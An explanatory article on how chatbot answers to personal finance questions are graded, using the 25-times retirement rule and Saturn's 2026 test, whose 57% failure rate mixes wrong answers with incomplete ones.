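# When a short chatbot answer to a personal finance question counts as correct

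## What a short answer to a money question contains and leaves out

A chatbot such as ChatGPT can answer "How much do I need to retire?" with "about 25 times your yearly spending." This is a top-line answer, a short reply that gives the main point without the conditions and exceptions an adviser would add. It relies on a rule of thumb that ignores most personal circumstances. People who test chatbots disagree about whether to mark such a reply right, incomplete or wrong, and the error rates they publish depend partly on how much they expected it to contain.

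A great many people now ask chatbots about money. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) puts the number who bring ChatGPT questions about budgets, investments and future goals at more than 200 million a month. In the United States, 53% of bank customers told a consumer research company that they had turned to AI for financial advice in the previous three months, according to JD Power's *Retail Banks Expand Financial Advice but Struggle to Drive Sustained Customer Engagement* (2026). Other surveys give lower figures. A JD Power survey of 4,000 people, which appears in WNYC's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?*, found 40% over three months. A Gallup poll found that only about one in five of the Americans who had sought financial advice in the past year had used AI for it, as Morga (2026), in *Some US adults are using AI for financial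 guidance*, reported. The surveys put different questions to different groups, so there is little point in averaging them. ("Advice" has its everyday meaning here; the legal one is narrower.)

### Where the 25 comes from

The 25 is 1 ÷ 0.04. If a retiree can safely withdraw 4% of their savings in the first year, they need savings of 25 times that withdrawal. The 4% figure comes from William Bengen, an American financial planner, who published it in 1994. As the personal finance magazine Money summarises the rule, a retiree withdraws 4% in the first year, then raises the dollar amount each year with inflation, and can count on the savings lasting at least three decades.

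Bengen arrived at the 4% rule by searching market history back to 1926 for the worst time to have retired, then calculating how much someone who retired then could have withdrawn for 30 years. The answer was 4.15%, which media coverage later rounded down, according to Oswego County Business' *The 4% Rule for Retirement Gets an Update. Here's The New Formula*. Most retirees have had better luck. *The State of Retirement Income* (2025), an annual study by the investment research firm Morningstar, includes a similar historical calculation for a portfolio split evenly between stocks and bonds. Someone who retired in late 1968 could have started by withdrawing 3.9% of their savings, and someone who retired in mid-1982 could have started at 10.5%. The 1982 retiree would have needed savings of less than ten times the first withdrawal. Bengen told the consumer finance site Bankrate that people overlook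 this, and that the rule is "designed for only the most conservative person".

The published rates have since diverged. Bengen's 2025 book, *A Richer Retirement*, recommends 4.7%, and in an interview with ThinkAdvisor (2025) Bengen suggested about 5.5% for someone retiring today. Morningstar gives a lower rate, 3.9% for a 30-year retirement. Its researchers generated 1,000 hypothetical patterns of future returns and looked for the highest starting rate that left some money at the end in at least 900 of them. Their estimate has changed with each edition, from 3.3% in 2021 to 4.0% in 2023 and 3.7% in 2024, according to Morningstar's *What's a Safe Retirement Withdrawal Rate for 2026?* The 3.9% dates from December 2025, and Beren (2026) still used that edition a year later in *Uncomfortable Math*. For retirees in the UK, Morningstar gives 4.1%.

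Much of the gap between Bengen's and Morningstar's withdrawal rates arises because Bengen uses past returns, while Morningstar uses forecasts of lower stock returns. When Morningstar's researchers used historical returns in their own model, the rate for an even split of stocks and bonds rose to 4.4%. They also found that retirees willing to cut their withdrawals after bad years could start with a rate as high as 5.7%.

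### The sum, with and without Social Security

Take a person who expects to spend $60,000 a year in retirement. Twenty-five times that is $1.5 million. But most American retirees also receive Social Security, the federal pension, and the withdrawal rates above apply only to what comes out of savings. The fuller sum is:

savings target = (yearly spending − yearly income from other sources) ÷ first-year withdrawal rate

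If Social Security pays $24,000 of the $60,000, savings must supply $36,000, and 25 times $36,000 is $900,000. The table applies the main published rates to both versions.

| Basis of the rate | First-year rate | Multiple | Target, no other income | Target, with $24,000 of Social Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengen's 1994 rule, 30 years | 4.0% | 25.0 | $1,500,000 | $900,000 |
| Morningstar, 30 years | 3.9% | 25.6 | $1,538,000 | $923,000 |
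| Morningstar, 35 years | 3.5% | 28.6 | $1,714,000 | $1,029,000 |
| Bengen's 2025 book, 30 years | 4.7% | 21.3 | $1,277,000 | $766,000 |
| Morningstar, flexible spending, 30 years | 5.7% | 17.5 | $1,053,000 | $632,000 |

Experts disagree about the withdrawal rate, but for this person, subtracting Social Security from annual spending matters more. Skipping that step adds $600,000 to the savings target under the 25-times rule. Using Bengen's 4.7% rate instead of Morningstar's 3.9% lowers the target by about $157,000 if the person withdraws $36,000 a year.

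### What an adviser would ask next

Retirement age changes two of the inputs. Someone who stops work at 62 may need the money for 35 years, which lowers Morningstar's rate to 3.5%. Claiming Social Security at 62 also permanently cuts the monthly benefit by 30%, according to Beren. If the $24,000 is what our person would receive by waiting until 67, claiming at 62 reduces it to $16,800. Savings then have to supply $43,200, and the target at 3.5% is about $1.23 million, over a third more than the $900,000. Retiring at 62 is not unusual. In a survey of 2,000 retirees by the insurer MassMutual, cited by Morningstar, the average retirement age was 62 and nearly half had stopped earlier than they planned.

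The same early retiree also faces health costs. Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans, begins at 65. Morningstar reports average premiums of $800 to $1,200 a month in 2025 for people aged 62 to 65 who buy their own insurance on the public marketplace. A worker whose employer now pays most of the premium may well have left that expense out of the $60,000. Morningstar researchers also estimate that 43% of baby boomers will incur long-term care costs, averaging $242,373. When they doubled spending in the last two years of a 30-year retirement to model this expense, the safe starting withdrawal rate fell from 3.9% to 3.5%.

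Tax also affects how much a person needs to save. Withdrawals from a traditional IRA, a retirement account that savers generally fund with untaxed income, count as taxable income. Withdrawals from a Roth IRA, which savers fund with taxed income, are normally tax-free. If tax takes 10% of each withdrawal, a person who needs $36,000 to live on must withdraw $40,000, and 25 times $40,000 is $1 million. Morningstar's rates don't account for tax or fund charges. Charges of 1% a year lower the 3.9% rate to 3.4%.

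A partner complicates nearly all of this. A couple may have two Social Security benefits, which reduce what they need from savings, but the savings have to last until the second death, and the survivor generally keeps only the larger benefit. If one of them needs long-term care and they apply for Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, its limits on income and assets can strain the healthy partner's finances.

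The last item on the list is the order of good and bad market years, which nobody can know in advance. Without withdrawals, a 20% loss and a 25% gain bring a portfolio back to where it began, in either order. With withdrawals, the order matters, because money taken out after a fall can't grow in the recovery. If a retiree starts with $900,000 and withdraws $36,000 at the beginning of each year, $819,000 remains after two years when the loss comes first and $835,200 when the gain does. The effect compounds over decades. In Morningstar's simulations of retirees who held only stocks, nearly 70% of those who ran out of money had investments that had lost value by the end of the fifth year. Retirees whose portfolios had gained over those five years had only about a 4% chance of running out later.

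### Three things "correct" can mean

None of this settles whether "about 25 times your yearly spending" is a correct answer, because the word covers at least three different tests.

One test is whether everything the reply states is true, and it mostly passes. The word "about" covers the difference between 25 and Morningstar's 25.6, and the rule has published research behind it. The problem is the word "spending", because 25 times total spending is the wrong amount for a person with $24,000 of Social Security. A strict grader could call that an error, while a lenient one would call it an omission. Whether an answer is true can also depend on facts the chatbot was never given. Danielle Harrison, a financial planner in Missouri, asked an AI model how to structure the family business, and it firmly recommended an S corporation, a form with some tax advantages. As Harrison supplied more details,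 the recommendation changed to an LLC, WNYC reports.

A second test is that nothing important is missing. An adviser could lengthen the list of questions almost without end, so a workable threshold is the material omission, a missing fact that would change what a sensible user does, at a cost that matters. Social Security meets that threshold because it changes the savings target by $600,000. The difference between 4.0% and 3.9%, worth $23,000 on the smaller target, probably does not. AARP's *Could ChatGPT Be Your Retirement Planner?* provides a clear example. The American organisation for older people had financial professionals review answers from an early version of ChatGPT. Asked how a 52-year-old could reach $1 million in an IRA by 67, ChatGPT recommended saving about $1,302 a month. It did not mention that this would put the saver well over the legal limit on yearly IRA contributions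 in the first year, or that the US tax authority charges a 6% penalty on the excess for every year it stays in the account.

The third test is that a person who follows the answer does well, and the 25-times rule can lead people to save too much or too little. Our person with Social Security might work for years to save $600,000 that the plan did not require. A 62-year-old who resigns on reaching 25 times might run short. Market luck also matters. According to Morningstar, retirees who have started on the 4% rule since 2022 have lower odds of success than those who started with Morningstar's own, more cautious rates. How much this matters depends on whether people act on what they read, and some evidence suggests they do. In JD Power's *Financially Stressed Canadians Expect Banks to Provide Guidance but Turn to AI* (2026), 41% of Canadian AI users said they used it for financial advice, and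 73% of those acted on it, though acting might mean anything from cancelling a subscription to leaving a job.

An answer can easily pass one test and fail the other. If a chatbot dated Bengen's article to 1995, it would be wrong, but the error wouldn't harm anyone's retirement. The IRA answer did harm because it left information out.

### The terms graders use

Graders have to choose between an expert standard and a user standard. Under the expert standard, they compare an answer with what a competent professional would have said to the same question. AARP applied this standard when a certified planner faulted ChatGPT's reply on when to claim Social Security for omitting the 30% cut at 62 and the 77% higher benefit for waiting from 62 to 70. Under the user standard, graders consider how well an answer serves what the person asking is likely to do with it. A 61-year-old about to resign could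 lose a great deal by relying on "25 times", while a 30-year-old deciding whether to save a little more would lose almost nothing.

Expected depth is how much detail, qualification and tailoring a grader requires before calling an answer correct. OpenAI sets it high for its own product, saying that a helpful response must account for a person's income, spending, balances, debts, goals and timing. Experts don't always prefer more detail, though. One of AARP's planners complained that the IRA answer buried its result under a page of formulas that most clients would not want to see.

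A grader can make such expectations explicit in a rubric, which is a list of criteria, sometimes weighted, for marking each answer. A required element is a figure, rule, warning or deadline that the answer must contain. A rubric for the retirement question might have three required elements: the multiple of 25, the subtraction of Social Security, and a warning that early retirement raises the target.

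The same rubric can produce very different marks depending on how it is scored. Under all-pass scoring, an answer passes only if every required element is present and right, so a reply that gave the multiple and the subtraction but no warning would fail. Under partial credit, an answer earns marks for the parts it gets right, so with equal weights that reply would score two thirds. The choice directly affects the headline error rate, the percentage of "wrong" answers that the press and public associate with a study. If a chatbot answers ten questions, each with ten required elements, and misses one element each time, its error rate is 100% under all-pass scoring, but its average mark is 90% under partial credit.

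## Saturn's 2026 test, where every required point must be present

In September 2026, news outlets in several countries reported that AI models get financial questions wrong 57% of the time. The figure comes from *Artificial Authority* (2026), a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Grok on British money questions by Saturn, a London company that sells AI software to financial advisers. Saturn used all-pass scoring, so an answer failed if it left out any required point. By Saturn's own count, more than half of the failures were omissions.

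### How Saturn ran and marked the test

Saturn's in-house team asked 18 models 121 questions about debt, student loans, mortgages, pensions, inheritance tax and retirement planning. The team asked each question five times, because a chatbot's answer can change from one attempt to the next, and collected 605 answers per model, or 10,890 in total. The headline figures exclude one retired model (Randall, 2026, *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*), so they are based on 17 models and about 10,300 answers.

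Randall says each question had its own list of required figures, rules, warnings and deadlines. Saturn failed any answer that contained a factual error, missed a key point or left out an important warning, according to Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time*. An answer that invented a tax rule therefore got the same mark as one whose only fault was leaving out a required deadline.

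| Models and questions | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 current models, all questions | 43% | 57% |
| All 17, easiest questions | 54% | 46% |
| All 17, hard questions | 12% | 88% |
| Paid models, all questions | 51% | 49% |
| Free models, all questions | 37% | 63% |
| Free models, hardest questions | 7% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5 (reasoning), the best model | 61% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 (reasoning), hard questions | 33% | 67% |
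| Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst model | 18% | 82% |

Saturn's hard questions were scenarios in several parts, where tax rules interact and the answer needs precise figures. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash failed 99% of them. It is more surprising that the models failed 46% of the easiest questions, which covered general financial literacy and required no calculation. It is more likely that many of these answers were accurate but left out something on Saturn's list than that current models are wrong about nearly half of basic personal finance, though Saturn's headline results do not split the types of failure by difficulty.

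The 57% failure rate also depends on which models and questions were included. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%, so the overall rate implies about ten free models and seven paid ones. Saturn could have reported 49% by testing only paid models, or 46% by asking only easy questions. Small gaps between models, such as Grok 4.5's 59% failure rate and ChatGPT-5.6 Luna's 58%, mean little. Each model was asked every question five times, but repeating a question gives less information than asking a new one. If a model's five attempts mostly agree, the test is effectively a sample of 121 questions, and the standard error of the model's score is about 4.5 percentage points.

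Since the test, Google has released Gemini 4, and the strongest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI are now Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These models would probably score higher. In Saturn's results, newer models generally did better than older ones, according to 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese account of the Financial Times's coverage. How much higher depends on whether they know more or simply include more in their answers, since either would help under all-pass scoring.

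### What the failing answers got wrong

Randall gives the share of failures in four categories. Multiplying each share by 57 shows how many answers in every 100 it represents.

| Reason for failing | Share of failures | Answers per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete in some way the other categories don't cover | 37.1% | 21.1 |
| Missing a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10.5 |
| Invented rule | 6.1% | 3.5 |
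| Outdated rule | 2.3% | 1.3 |
| All other reasons | 36.1% | 20.6 |

The first two categories are omissions, and together they account for about 32 percentage points of the 57% failure rate. If a grader forgave all of them, the pass rate would rise from 43% to about 75%.

That is an upper bound on the effect of forgiving these two categories, because some of the omissions must have been material. An answer that explains a tax relief but omits the deadline for claiming it is of little use to someone who then misses the deadline. If half of the omissions were material, a grader who forgave only the other half would pass about 59% of answers. If Saturn's graders filed each failed answer under its main fault, some of the "incomplete" ones will also contain a false statement and would still fail.

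The remaining 36.1% of failures could instead raise the figure. Actuarial Post lists calculation errors, missed risk warnings and upcoming tax changes that the models ignored. A calculation error makes an answer wrong, but a missed warning is another omission, and it may well have been counted in a separate category. If so, a grader who also forgave missing warnings could pass more than 75%.

About 5 in every 100 answers contain an invented or outdated rule, which any grader would mark wrong. Calculation errors and other false statements add to that. So Saturn's results, including the 57%, are compatible with quite different estimates of how often chatbots tell people something untrue.

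### A longer list lowers the score

All-pass scores depend heavily on how many required elements each question has. Suppose a model includes any given element, and gets it right, with probability p. If the elements are independent, the chance of getting two right is p × p, and each further element multiplies the chance by p again. For a list of k elements,

pass rate = pᵏ

With p = 0.9 and k = 8, the pass rate is 0.9⁸, or 43%. A model that gets nine points in ten right would therefore match Saturn's overall result if each question had eight required elements. (The eight is an illustration and not Saturn's number.)

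| Chance of getting each element right | 1 element | 4 elements | 8 elements | 12 elements | 20 elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 66% | 43% | 28% | 12% |
| 95% | 95% | 81% | 66% | 54% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 96% | 92% | 89% | 82% |

The top row ends at 12%, which is also Saturn's pass rate on hard questions. With six elements it would be 53%, close to the 54% on easy ones. List length alone could therefore produce the whole drop from easy to hard, even if the model were equally reliable on every point. It probably doesn't explain all of the drop, since hard questions need calculations, which are easier to get wrong than definitions. But a question about several interacting tax rules will have a longer list, so some of the drop must come from the scoring.

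The formula also shows how all-pass scoring widens the gaps between models. If every question had eight elements, Claude Opus 5's 61% pass rate would correspond to getting 94% of elements right, and Claude Haiku 4.5's 18% to about 81%. Opus passes more than three times as often as Haiku, but the difference per element would be 13 percentage points. To pass 90% of such questions, a model would have to get 98.7% of elements right.

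Treating the elements of an answer as independent is only an approximation, because they tend to be right or wrong together. A model that misreads a pension question as one about savings accounts will miss every element. In the extreme case, one answer in ten misses every element and the other nine are perfect. Each element is still right 90% of the time, but the pass rate is also 90%, however long the list is.

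A chatbot that keeps its answers short may also leave out one warning to make room for another, which spreads the omissions over more answers and makes more of them fail. With eight elements, each right 90% of the time, the pass rate is 20% if no answer misses more than one. Depending on how the misses overlap, the rate could be anywhere from 20% to 90%, and it is 43% if the elements are independent.

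Some required points are also more likely to appear than others. If a model's answers to a question include one obscure required point only half the time, its pass rate on that question can't exceed 50%, even if everything else is always right. A grader who adds one such point to each question's list can halve the model's score.

### Answers that could have cost money

Some of the failures were serious under any standard. In the most expensive one, Claude Haiku 4.5 made a mistake about pension tax rules that could have left a saver with a £17,500 charge from HMRC, the UK tax authority. A saver who trusted the answer would have discovered the mistake only when the tax bill came. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a free model and performed worst in the test, so its answer is a fair example of what people who use free models might get, but a poor guide to what a paying user would see.

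Another Claude answer included a made-up rule that graduates can stop repaying their student loans if they move abroad. UK borrowers abroad still have to repay, and the Student Loans Company can set a fixed monthly amount for those who don't report their income. A graduate who followed the answer could have had to make higher repayments than before. A Gemini model told a borrower that a mortgage payment holiday, an agreed break from monthly payments, would not damage their credit score. A payment holiday can lower the score, which makes it harder to get a good rate on the next mortgage.

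Saturn also objected when models recommended paying off the debts with the highest interest first, ahead of priority bills such as rent and council tax. Someone behind on rent who follows this advice could face eviction, and unpaid council tax can lead to visits from bailiffs. But the advice is a common rule of thumb, and it is good for a person with three credit cards and no arrears. Whether Saturn was right to fail these answers therefore depends on how much its questions revealed about the user. The answer was wrong if the question mentioned rent arrears, but if the question only asked which debts to repay first, the answer had a material omission for some of the people who might ask.

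This is the closest of the costly examples to an answer that failed only because it was incomplete, and it is unusually dangerous. In a more ordinary case, Claude might have correctly told the graduate that repayments continue abroad but not mentioned the need to report overseas income. That omission would matter, because failing to report leads to the higher repayments, but the graduate would at least know that the loan still had to be paid. Or Claude might have mentioned the reporting and left out only the income threshold in the new country. If the threshold were a required element, that answer would fail too, even though the graduate would learn the figure when reporting their income. All-pass scoring would give both answers the same mark as the answer that invented an exemption.

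The pension and mortgage errors show that harmful answers occur, which is important, but they don't represent the typical answer among the 57% counted as wrong. Saturn chose these examples from among the most serious and costly errors, and invented rules make up only 6.1% of failures. Its figures therefore don't support the claim in *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time* (Chen, 2026) that these errors "are not edge cases".

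### Why a grader might insist on everything

There is still a good case for strict marking. People who don't know a subject can't notice what an answer leaves out, and most people who ask a chatbot about pension tax don't know the subject. Saturn's researchers made this point about errors in general, according to Sostav.ru's *ИИ не прошел проверку на финансовую грамотность* (2026), a Russian account of the Financial Times's report. The models also gave wrong answers in the same fluent, authoritative tone as right ones, so users get no hint about when to check.

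In a survey by the British price comparison service Uswitch, 18% of UK adults and 40% of Gen Z had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without a second opinion, as Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reported. "Personal" here includes health and careers as well as money, so the share for financial decisions alone will be lower. More direct evidence comes from Sarah Coles of the investment platform AJ Bell. She told the Financial Times, according to 金融界, that some advisers have heard from clients who received odd suggestions from AI and wanted to know whether the damage was already done.

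A chatbot's advice doesn't come with the duty of care that a licensed adviser owes a client, so the user has little recourse if it turns out badly. Yet the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, found that more than a quarter of consumers trust AI for financial advice, according to PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026). The people least able to pay for an adviser are also the most likely to use free models, which failed most often, and they have nobody to supply the points a model leaves out.

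For Saturn's hard questions, I would add, the distinction between incomplete and wrong often disappears.

If someone asks how much tax they will owe and the model overlooks one rule, the amount will be wrong, even if the answer explains the other rules well. Partial credit would reward that explanation even though the user needed the correct amount.

### Objections to the strict standard

That argument is much weaker for easy questions, where an answer can omit something and still be right about the rest. According to 金融界, Coles thinks people who need substantial support should get professional advice, but sees a use for AI in budgeting, basic research and finding where someone overspends. Less is at stake in these tasks, since someone who gets an incomplete answer about a grocery budget can correct the budget next month. All-pass scoring doesn't reflect this difference unless the rubric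 requires fewer points for questions where less is at stake.

The scoring also favours long answers. A chatbot that adds every conceivable warning is more likely to cover the required points, and the all-pass rule itself does not penalise the extra length. Users may not read that far, which was the AARP planner's complaint about the page of formulas. People also normally ask a chatbot follow-up questions, and a mark for a single answer gives no credit for what they could learn that way.

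The headline results also lack a human comparison. A competent adviser who had to answer 121 questions in writing, without asking the client anything, would surely leave out some required elements too. The models' 43% pass rate would be alarming if advisers passed 90% of the time, but if advisers passed 55%, it would reflect the strictness of the lists more than the weakness of the models.

Saturn also has a commercial interest. The company serves more than 750 advice firms and 6,500 advisers, according to Randall, and these compete with free chatbots for people's trust. Its chief executive, Amal Jolly, has used the results to call on the Financial Conduct Authority to regulate AI, and Chen notes that Saturn has a commercial stake in that outcome. Saturn's emphasis is slightly different in its own summary, where it asks whether guardrails on AI models, instead of "excessive regulation", would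 bring advice to more people sooner.

None of this makes the results false, and Saturn has reason to be careful, since its customers know the subject and could spot a bad rubric. But the people who wrote the lists made many small judgements about what an answer must contain, and these add up under all-pass scoring. If a model gets each element right 90% of the time, its error rate is 47% with six elements per question and 65% with ten. Two reasonable experts could easily differ by that much in how many elements they require. The ranking of the models is probably more robust than the 57%, because a longer list lowers every model's score.

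### How the press described the 57%

In its summary, Saturn says the models "made mistakes 57% of the time". Its announcement, which Actuarial Post appears to have printed largely unchanged, opens with "inaccurate financial advice" and "wrong answers". The explanation that answers could fail for missing key points comes much further down, after the individual models' scores.

Much of the coverage repeated the opening but left out the explanation. Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026), an early report in the British trade press, used "wrong answers" in its first sentence. A German headline, *KI-Chatbots liefern bei Finanzfragen in 57 Prozent der Fälle falsche Antworten* (2026), uses the German for "false answers". Tom's Guide's *AI could be costing you money* reported that chatbots "get most financial questions wrong". Judging by foreign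 accounts, the Financial Times and Sky seem to have done much the same. 金融界 attributes to the Financial Times the finding that 57% of answers contained errors, and RT's *Sky News* (2026) attributes to Sky the phrase "inaccurate financial advice".

Other writers were more careful, at least below the headline. Randall uses "wrong" in the headline but "incorrect or incomplete" in the first sentence, then explains the all-pass rule and lists the categories of failure. Chen also uses "wrong" in the headline and "incorrect or incomplete" in the text. Begeek's French report, *Conseils financiers : les IA affichent de sérieuses limites* (2026), has only "serious limits" in its headline and "false or incomplete" in its summary, but it later slips and describes the tools as mistaken in 57% of cases.

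Saturn found that 57% of answers omitted or got wrong at least one point that its team considered essential. Readers will take "wrong 57% of the time" to mean that most of what a chatbot tells them about money is untrue, and anyone who believes that might sensibly stop asking chatbots about money. Knowing what Saturn measured would instead give them a reason to ask what an answer had left out, and to check any figure or deadline before acting on it.

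Chen also writes that more than a dozen other outlets "independently corroborated" the findings, but reporting the same study doesn't corroborate it. That would require someone else to ask the models the questions again, or to mark the answers from Saturn's test against a different list of required points.

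## Tests that separate wrong answers from incomplete ones

Saturn's graders could only pass or fail an answer. Three smaller and earlier tests also had grades in between. Investing in the Web, a site that reviews brokers, had a separate category for incomplete answers. The economist Gary Smith gave half marks, and the staff of Money magazine gave letter grades. The models tested were from late 2024 and the first half of 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them, so the scores are out of date. The scoring methods are still useful because each treats a missing fact differently.

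### A yellow mark between green and red

Investment blogger Toni Vitali wrote up the Investing in the Web test in *ChatGPT Search Fails in 35% of Finance-Related Queries*. In November 2024, ChatGPT Search, a version of the chatbot that consults the web, answered 65 of 100 questions correctly. Another 29 answers were "incomplete and/or misleading" and 6 were incorrect. Vitali marked the three categories green, yellow and red, and published a comment on every answer. The comments are largely one person's opinion, but they are more useful than the totals.

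A general answer could be marked correct. Asked "How much should I save for my retirement?", ChatGPT listed the main factors and explained several savings frameworks that experts endorse, according to Money (2025). Vitali marked the answer correct, although the question gave no age, income or savings. Asked how much to save each month, ChatGPT offered the 50/30/20 rule, which assigns half of take-home pay to needs, 30% to wants and 20% to savings. Vitali called this a good rule of thumb that doesn't suit everyone, worried that too high a target would discourage people, and marked the answer incomplete. Vitali apparently accepted several rules with some conditions attached, but not one rule alone. By that standard, "about 25 times your yearly spending" would probably be incomplete.

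ChatGPT also got a yellow mark for its answer on the retirement age in Sweden, because it did not mention that the age is rising. (It left out occupational pensions too.) Today's age may be enough for a Swede about to claim a pension, but a 40-year-old who relies on it will plan to stop work too early.

The answer to "How to decide when to buy or sell an investment?" received a red mark, making it one of the six "incorrect" answers, although Vitali found some good suggestions in it and did not identify anything false. It failed because it omitted evidence on how hard it is to time the market, that is, to buy before prices rise and sell before they fall. According to Money's account, a warning against trying to do this is arguably the most important point to make. Someone who asks when to buy or sell may already assume that they can recognise the right moment, and a list of tips without the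 warning supports that assumption.

Elsewhere Vitali was more lenient. Vitali gave an explanation of the 4% rule a green mark even though it left out the risk of bad market years early in retirement, which Vitali considers one of the major risks. An answer about gold got a yellow mark for not mentioning that gold has done badly in some periods of high inflation. False statements also received different marks. ChatGPT said robo-advisers, automated investment services, charge at most 0.5%. Vitali pointed out that many charge more, and marked one answer with this error yellow and another red.

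A stricter sorting would count only the roughly seven answers in which Vitali identified a false or outdated statement. Five are red, four of them because of old or inaccurate figures for pensions and interest rates, and two are yellow. So 6% is a fair estimate of how often Vitali found something untrue, though it covers a slightly different set of answers.

### How 6% became 35%

The confusion started with Vitali's own title, which counts the 29 yellow answers as failures along with the 6 red ones, although the text describes ChatGPT Search as generally good and wrong in only 6% of cases.

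In January 2025, Jones (2025), in *AI responds to 35% of financial queries incorrectly*, changed "fails" to "incorrectly", but gave all three figures further down. Davis (2025), in *‘Well-Recognized Issues’*, did the same and added that one in three answers was "hallucinated", meaning made up by the model. Nothing in Vitali's comments supports that, since the usual complaint is a missing detail. In Gordoni's retelling of Davis's article, *Chat CPT Gets Lots of These Questions Wrong*, the 29% became "incorrect or misleading" instead of "incomplete or misleading".

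Later articles left out the 6%. According to Kiplinger's *I'm a Personal Finance Expert*, AI "often gets it wrong: 35% of the time". Its author, Pam Krueger, runs a service that matches people with financial advisers. Moneywise's *More and more people are trusting this tool for retirement savings help* cites Kiplinger for the 35% and calls it "bad advice" in the headline. Money.ca's *Should Canadians trust AI for retirement planning* presents Kiplinger's 35% and the Investing in the Web test as separate findings, which makes a single test look like two that agree. A reader of these articles would think ChatGPT was wrong almost six times as often as Vitali found.

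The College Investor, a personal finance website, had a similar experience when it tested AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with search results. Out of 100 financial searches, 57 summaries were correct, 12 were completely wrong and 31 were misleading or lacked important information, according to Good Money Guide. The completely wrong summaries included the claim that users could opt out of car insurance, while one of the 31 explained how a credit card works with little mention of interest. Search Engine Journal's headline, *Google's AI Fails At 43% Of Finance Queries, Study Finds*, adds the two groups together.

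### Half marks for sound analysis

In March 2025, Gary Smith, an emeritus professor at Pomona College, and two students, Isaac Warshaw and Valentina Liberman, put 12 questions to four models. Smith had already written a book called *The AI Delusion*, so he was not a neutral examiner. *LLMs Still Cannot be Trusted for Financial Advice*, published by Mind Matters, gave an answer 1 point if both the financial analysis and the arithmetic were right, 0.5 if only the analysis was right, and 0 if the analysis was wrong. ChatGPT-4o did best with 5 out of 12, followed by DeepSeek-V2 with 4, and Grok 3 Beta 3 and Gemini 2 with 1.5 each.

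Smith's half mark covers a different fault from Vitali's yellow one. Smith gives it for bad arithmetic, but gives nothing to an analysis that leaves out something essential, even if the sums are accurate. This priority is sensible because users can check a sum with a calculator but may not know that a consideration is missing.

The totals are hard to interpret, though. ChatGPT's 5 points could mean five perfect answers and seven worthless ones. All four models correctly answered one question, about paying a child's college costs, so ChatGPT had at least one perfect answer. It could have earned its other 4 points from eight answers with sound analysis but wrong sums. Its analysis was therefore sound on between five and nine of the 12 questions. Chance also matters in such a small test. Smith noted in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Inherently Frail and Unreliable* (Mind Matters, 2026) that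 a model may contradict itself when someone repeats a question seconds later. Two changed answers could move a score by as much as 17 percentage points.

One question called for the first-year return from buying a home to live in. All four models counted only the costs, on the grounds that a home brings in no money unless the owner rents it out, and gave returns between –6.68% and –16.33%. But a buyer who moves in no longer has to pay rent. *Assessing High House Prices* (Himmelberg, Mayer and Sinai, 2005) explains that economists treat that saving as part of the return on a house, like the dividend on a share.

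Smith's *Home Ownership* (Mind Matters, 2025) describes a real house near Indianapolis that shows how much the omission matters. The house cost $135,000 in 2005 and rented for $1,250 a month. The table uses Smith's figures for a buyer who lives in the house and either pays cash or borrows 80% of the price at 5.7%. The last row shows the return without counting the rent the buyer saves.

| First year | Cash purchase | With a mortgage |
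|---|---|---|
| Rent saved | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Mortgage payments | $0 | –$7,522 |
| Property tax, insurance and maintenance | –$4,303 | –$4,303 |
| Income tax saved | $733 | $2,447 |
| Net gain | $11,430 | $5,622 |
| Buyer's own money | $135,000 | $27,000 |
| Return | 8.5% | 20.8% |
| Return without the rent saved | –2.6% | –34.7% |

For the cash buyer, leaving out the rent turns a gain of 8.5% into a loss of 2.6%. The swing is much larger with a mortgage, because the same $15,000 is measured against a smaller stake. The conclusion would be false even if every other figure were correct. Such an answer would score 75% on a rubric that gave equal marks for the four cash flows in the mortgage column, even though a person who followed the answer would turn down a profitable purchase. Someone using this method would also reject almost any other house, however cheap, because it includes the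 costs of owning a home but leaves out the main benefit.

Smith's own calculation is also incomplete because it omits changes in the price of the house, which Himmelberg and colleagues count as the other part of the return. A 10% fall in the first year would have cost the owner $13,500, more than twice the $5,622 gain with a mortgage. Nobody knows next year's price, which is a good reason to leave it out of the calculation. But an adviser would mention that the price could change, and a strict grader could mark Smith's answer down for omitting this.

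### One shortcut, two results

The models also tended to compare loans by adding up the payments. This ignores the time value of money. A dollar due in 20 years is less of a burden than a dollar due today because the borrower can invest the money until then. Whether the shortcut does any harm depends on the question.

One of the 12 questions was about a $999.99 television on a rent-to-own plan, at $175.50 a month for 12 months. All four models correctly calculated the total as $2,106. Smith's team called the answers flawed because none gave the true annual interest rate, which is at least 166%. That is fair under the expert standard, but a shopper who learns that the television will cost more than twice its price already has a good reason to refuse the plan, and the exact rate would only strengthen that reason.

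Mind Matters' *What Kind of a “PhD-level Expert” Is ChatGPT 5.0?* (2025) describes a later test in which Smith asked GPT-5 whether to take a $24,000 car loan for one year at 10% or for 20 years at 1%. GPT-5 used the shortcut of comparing total interest and wrongly picked the one-year loan because its total was lower.

| | One year at 10% | 20 years at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $2,110 | $110 |
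| Total interest | $1,320 | $2,490 |
| Value today of all payments, if savings earn 5% | $24,650 | $16,720 |

The one-year loan saves about $1,170 in interest but costs the borrower almost $8,000 more in today's money. Smith calculates that the 20-year loan is better for anyone who can earn more than 0.48% on the money they keep by paying more slowly. Someone who would spend that money instead of investing it might still prefer to clear the debt sooner. According to Mind Matters' *Intelligence Demands More than Pressing a Lever to Obtain Water* (2025), Smith also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a similar choice of loans for a $1,200 refrigerator. It got the payments about right but, like GPT-5, chose the short, expensive loan.

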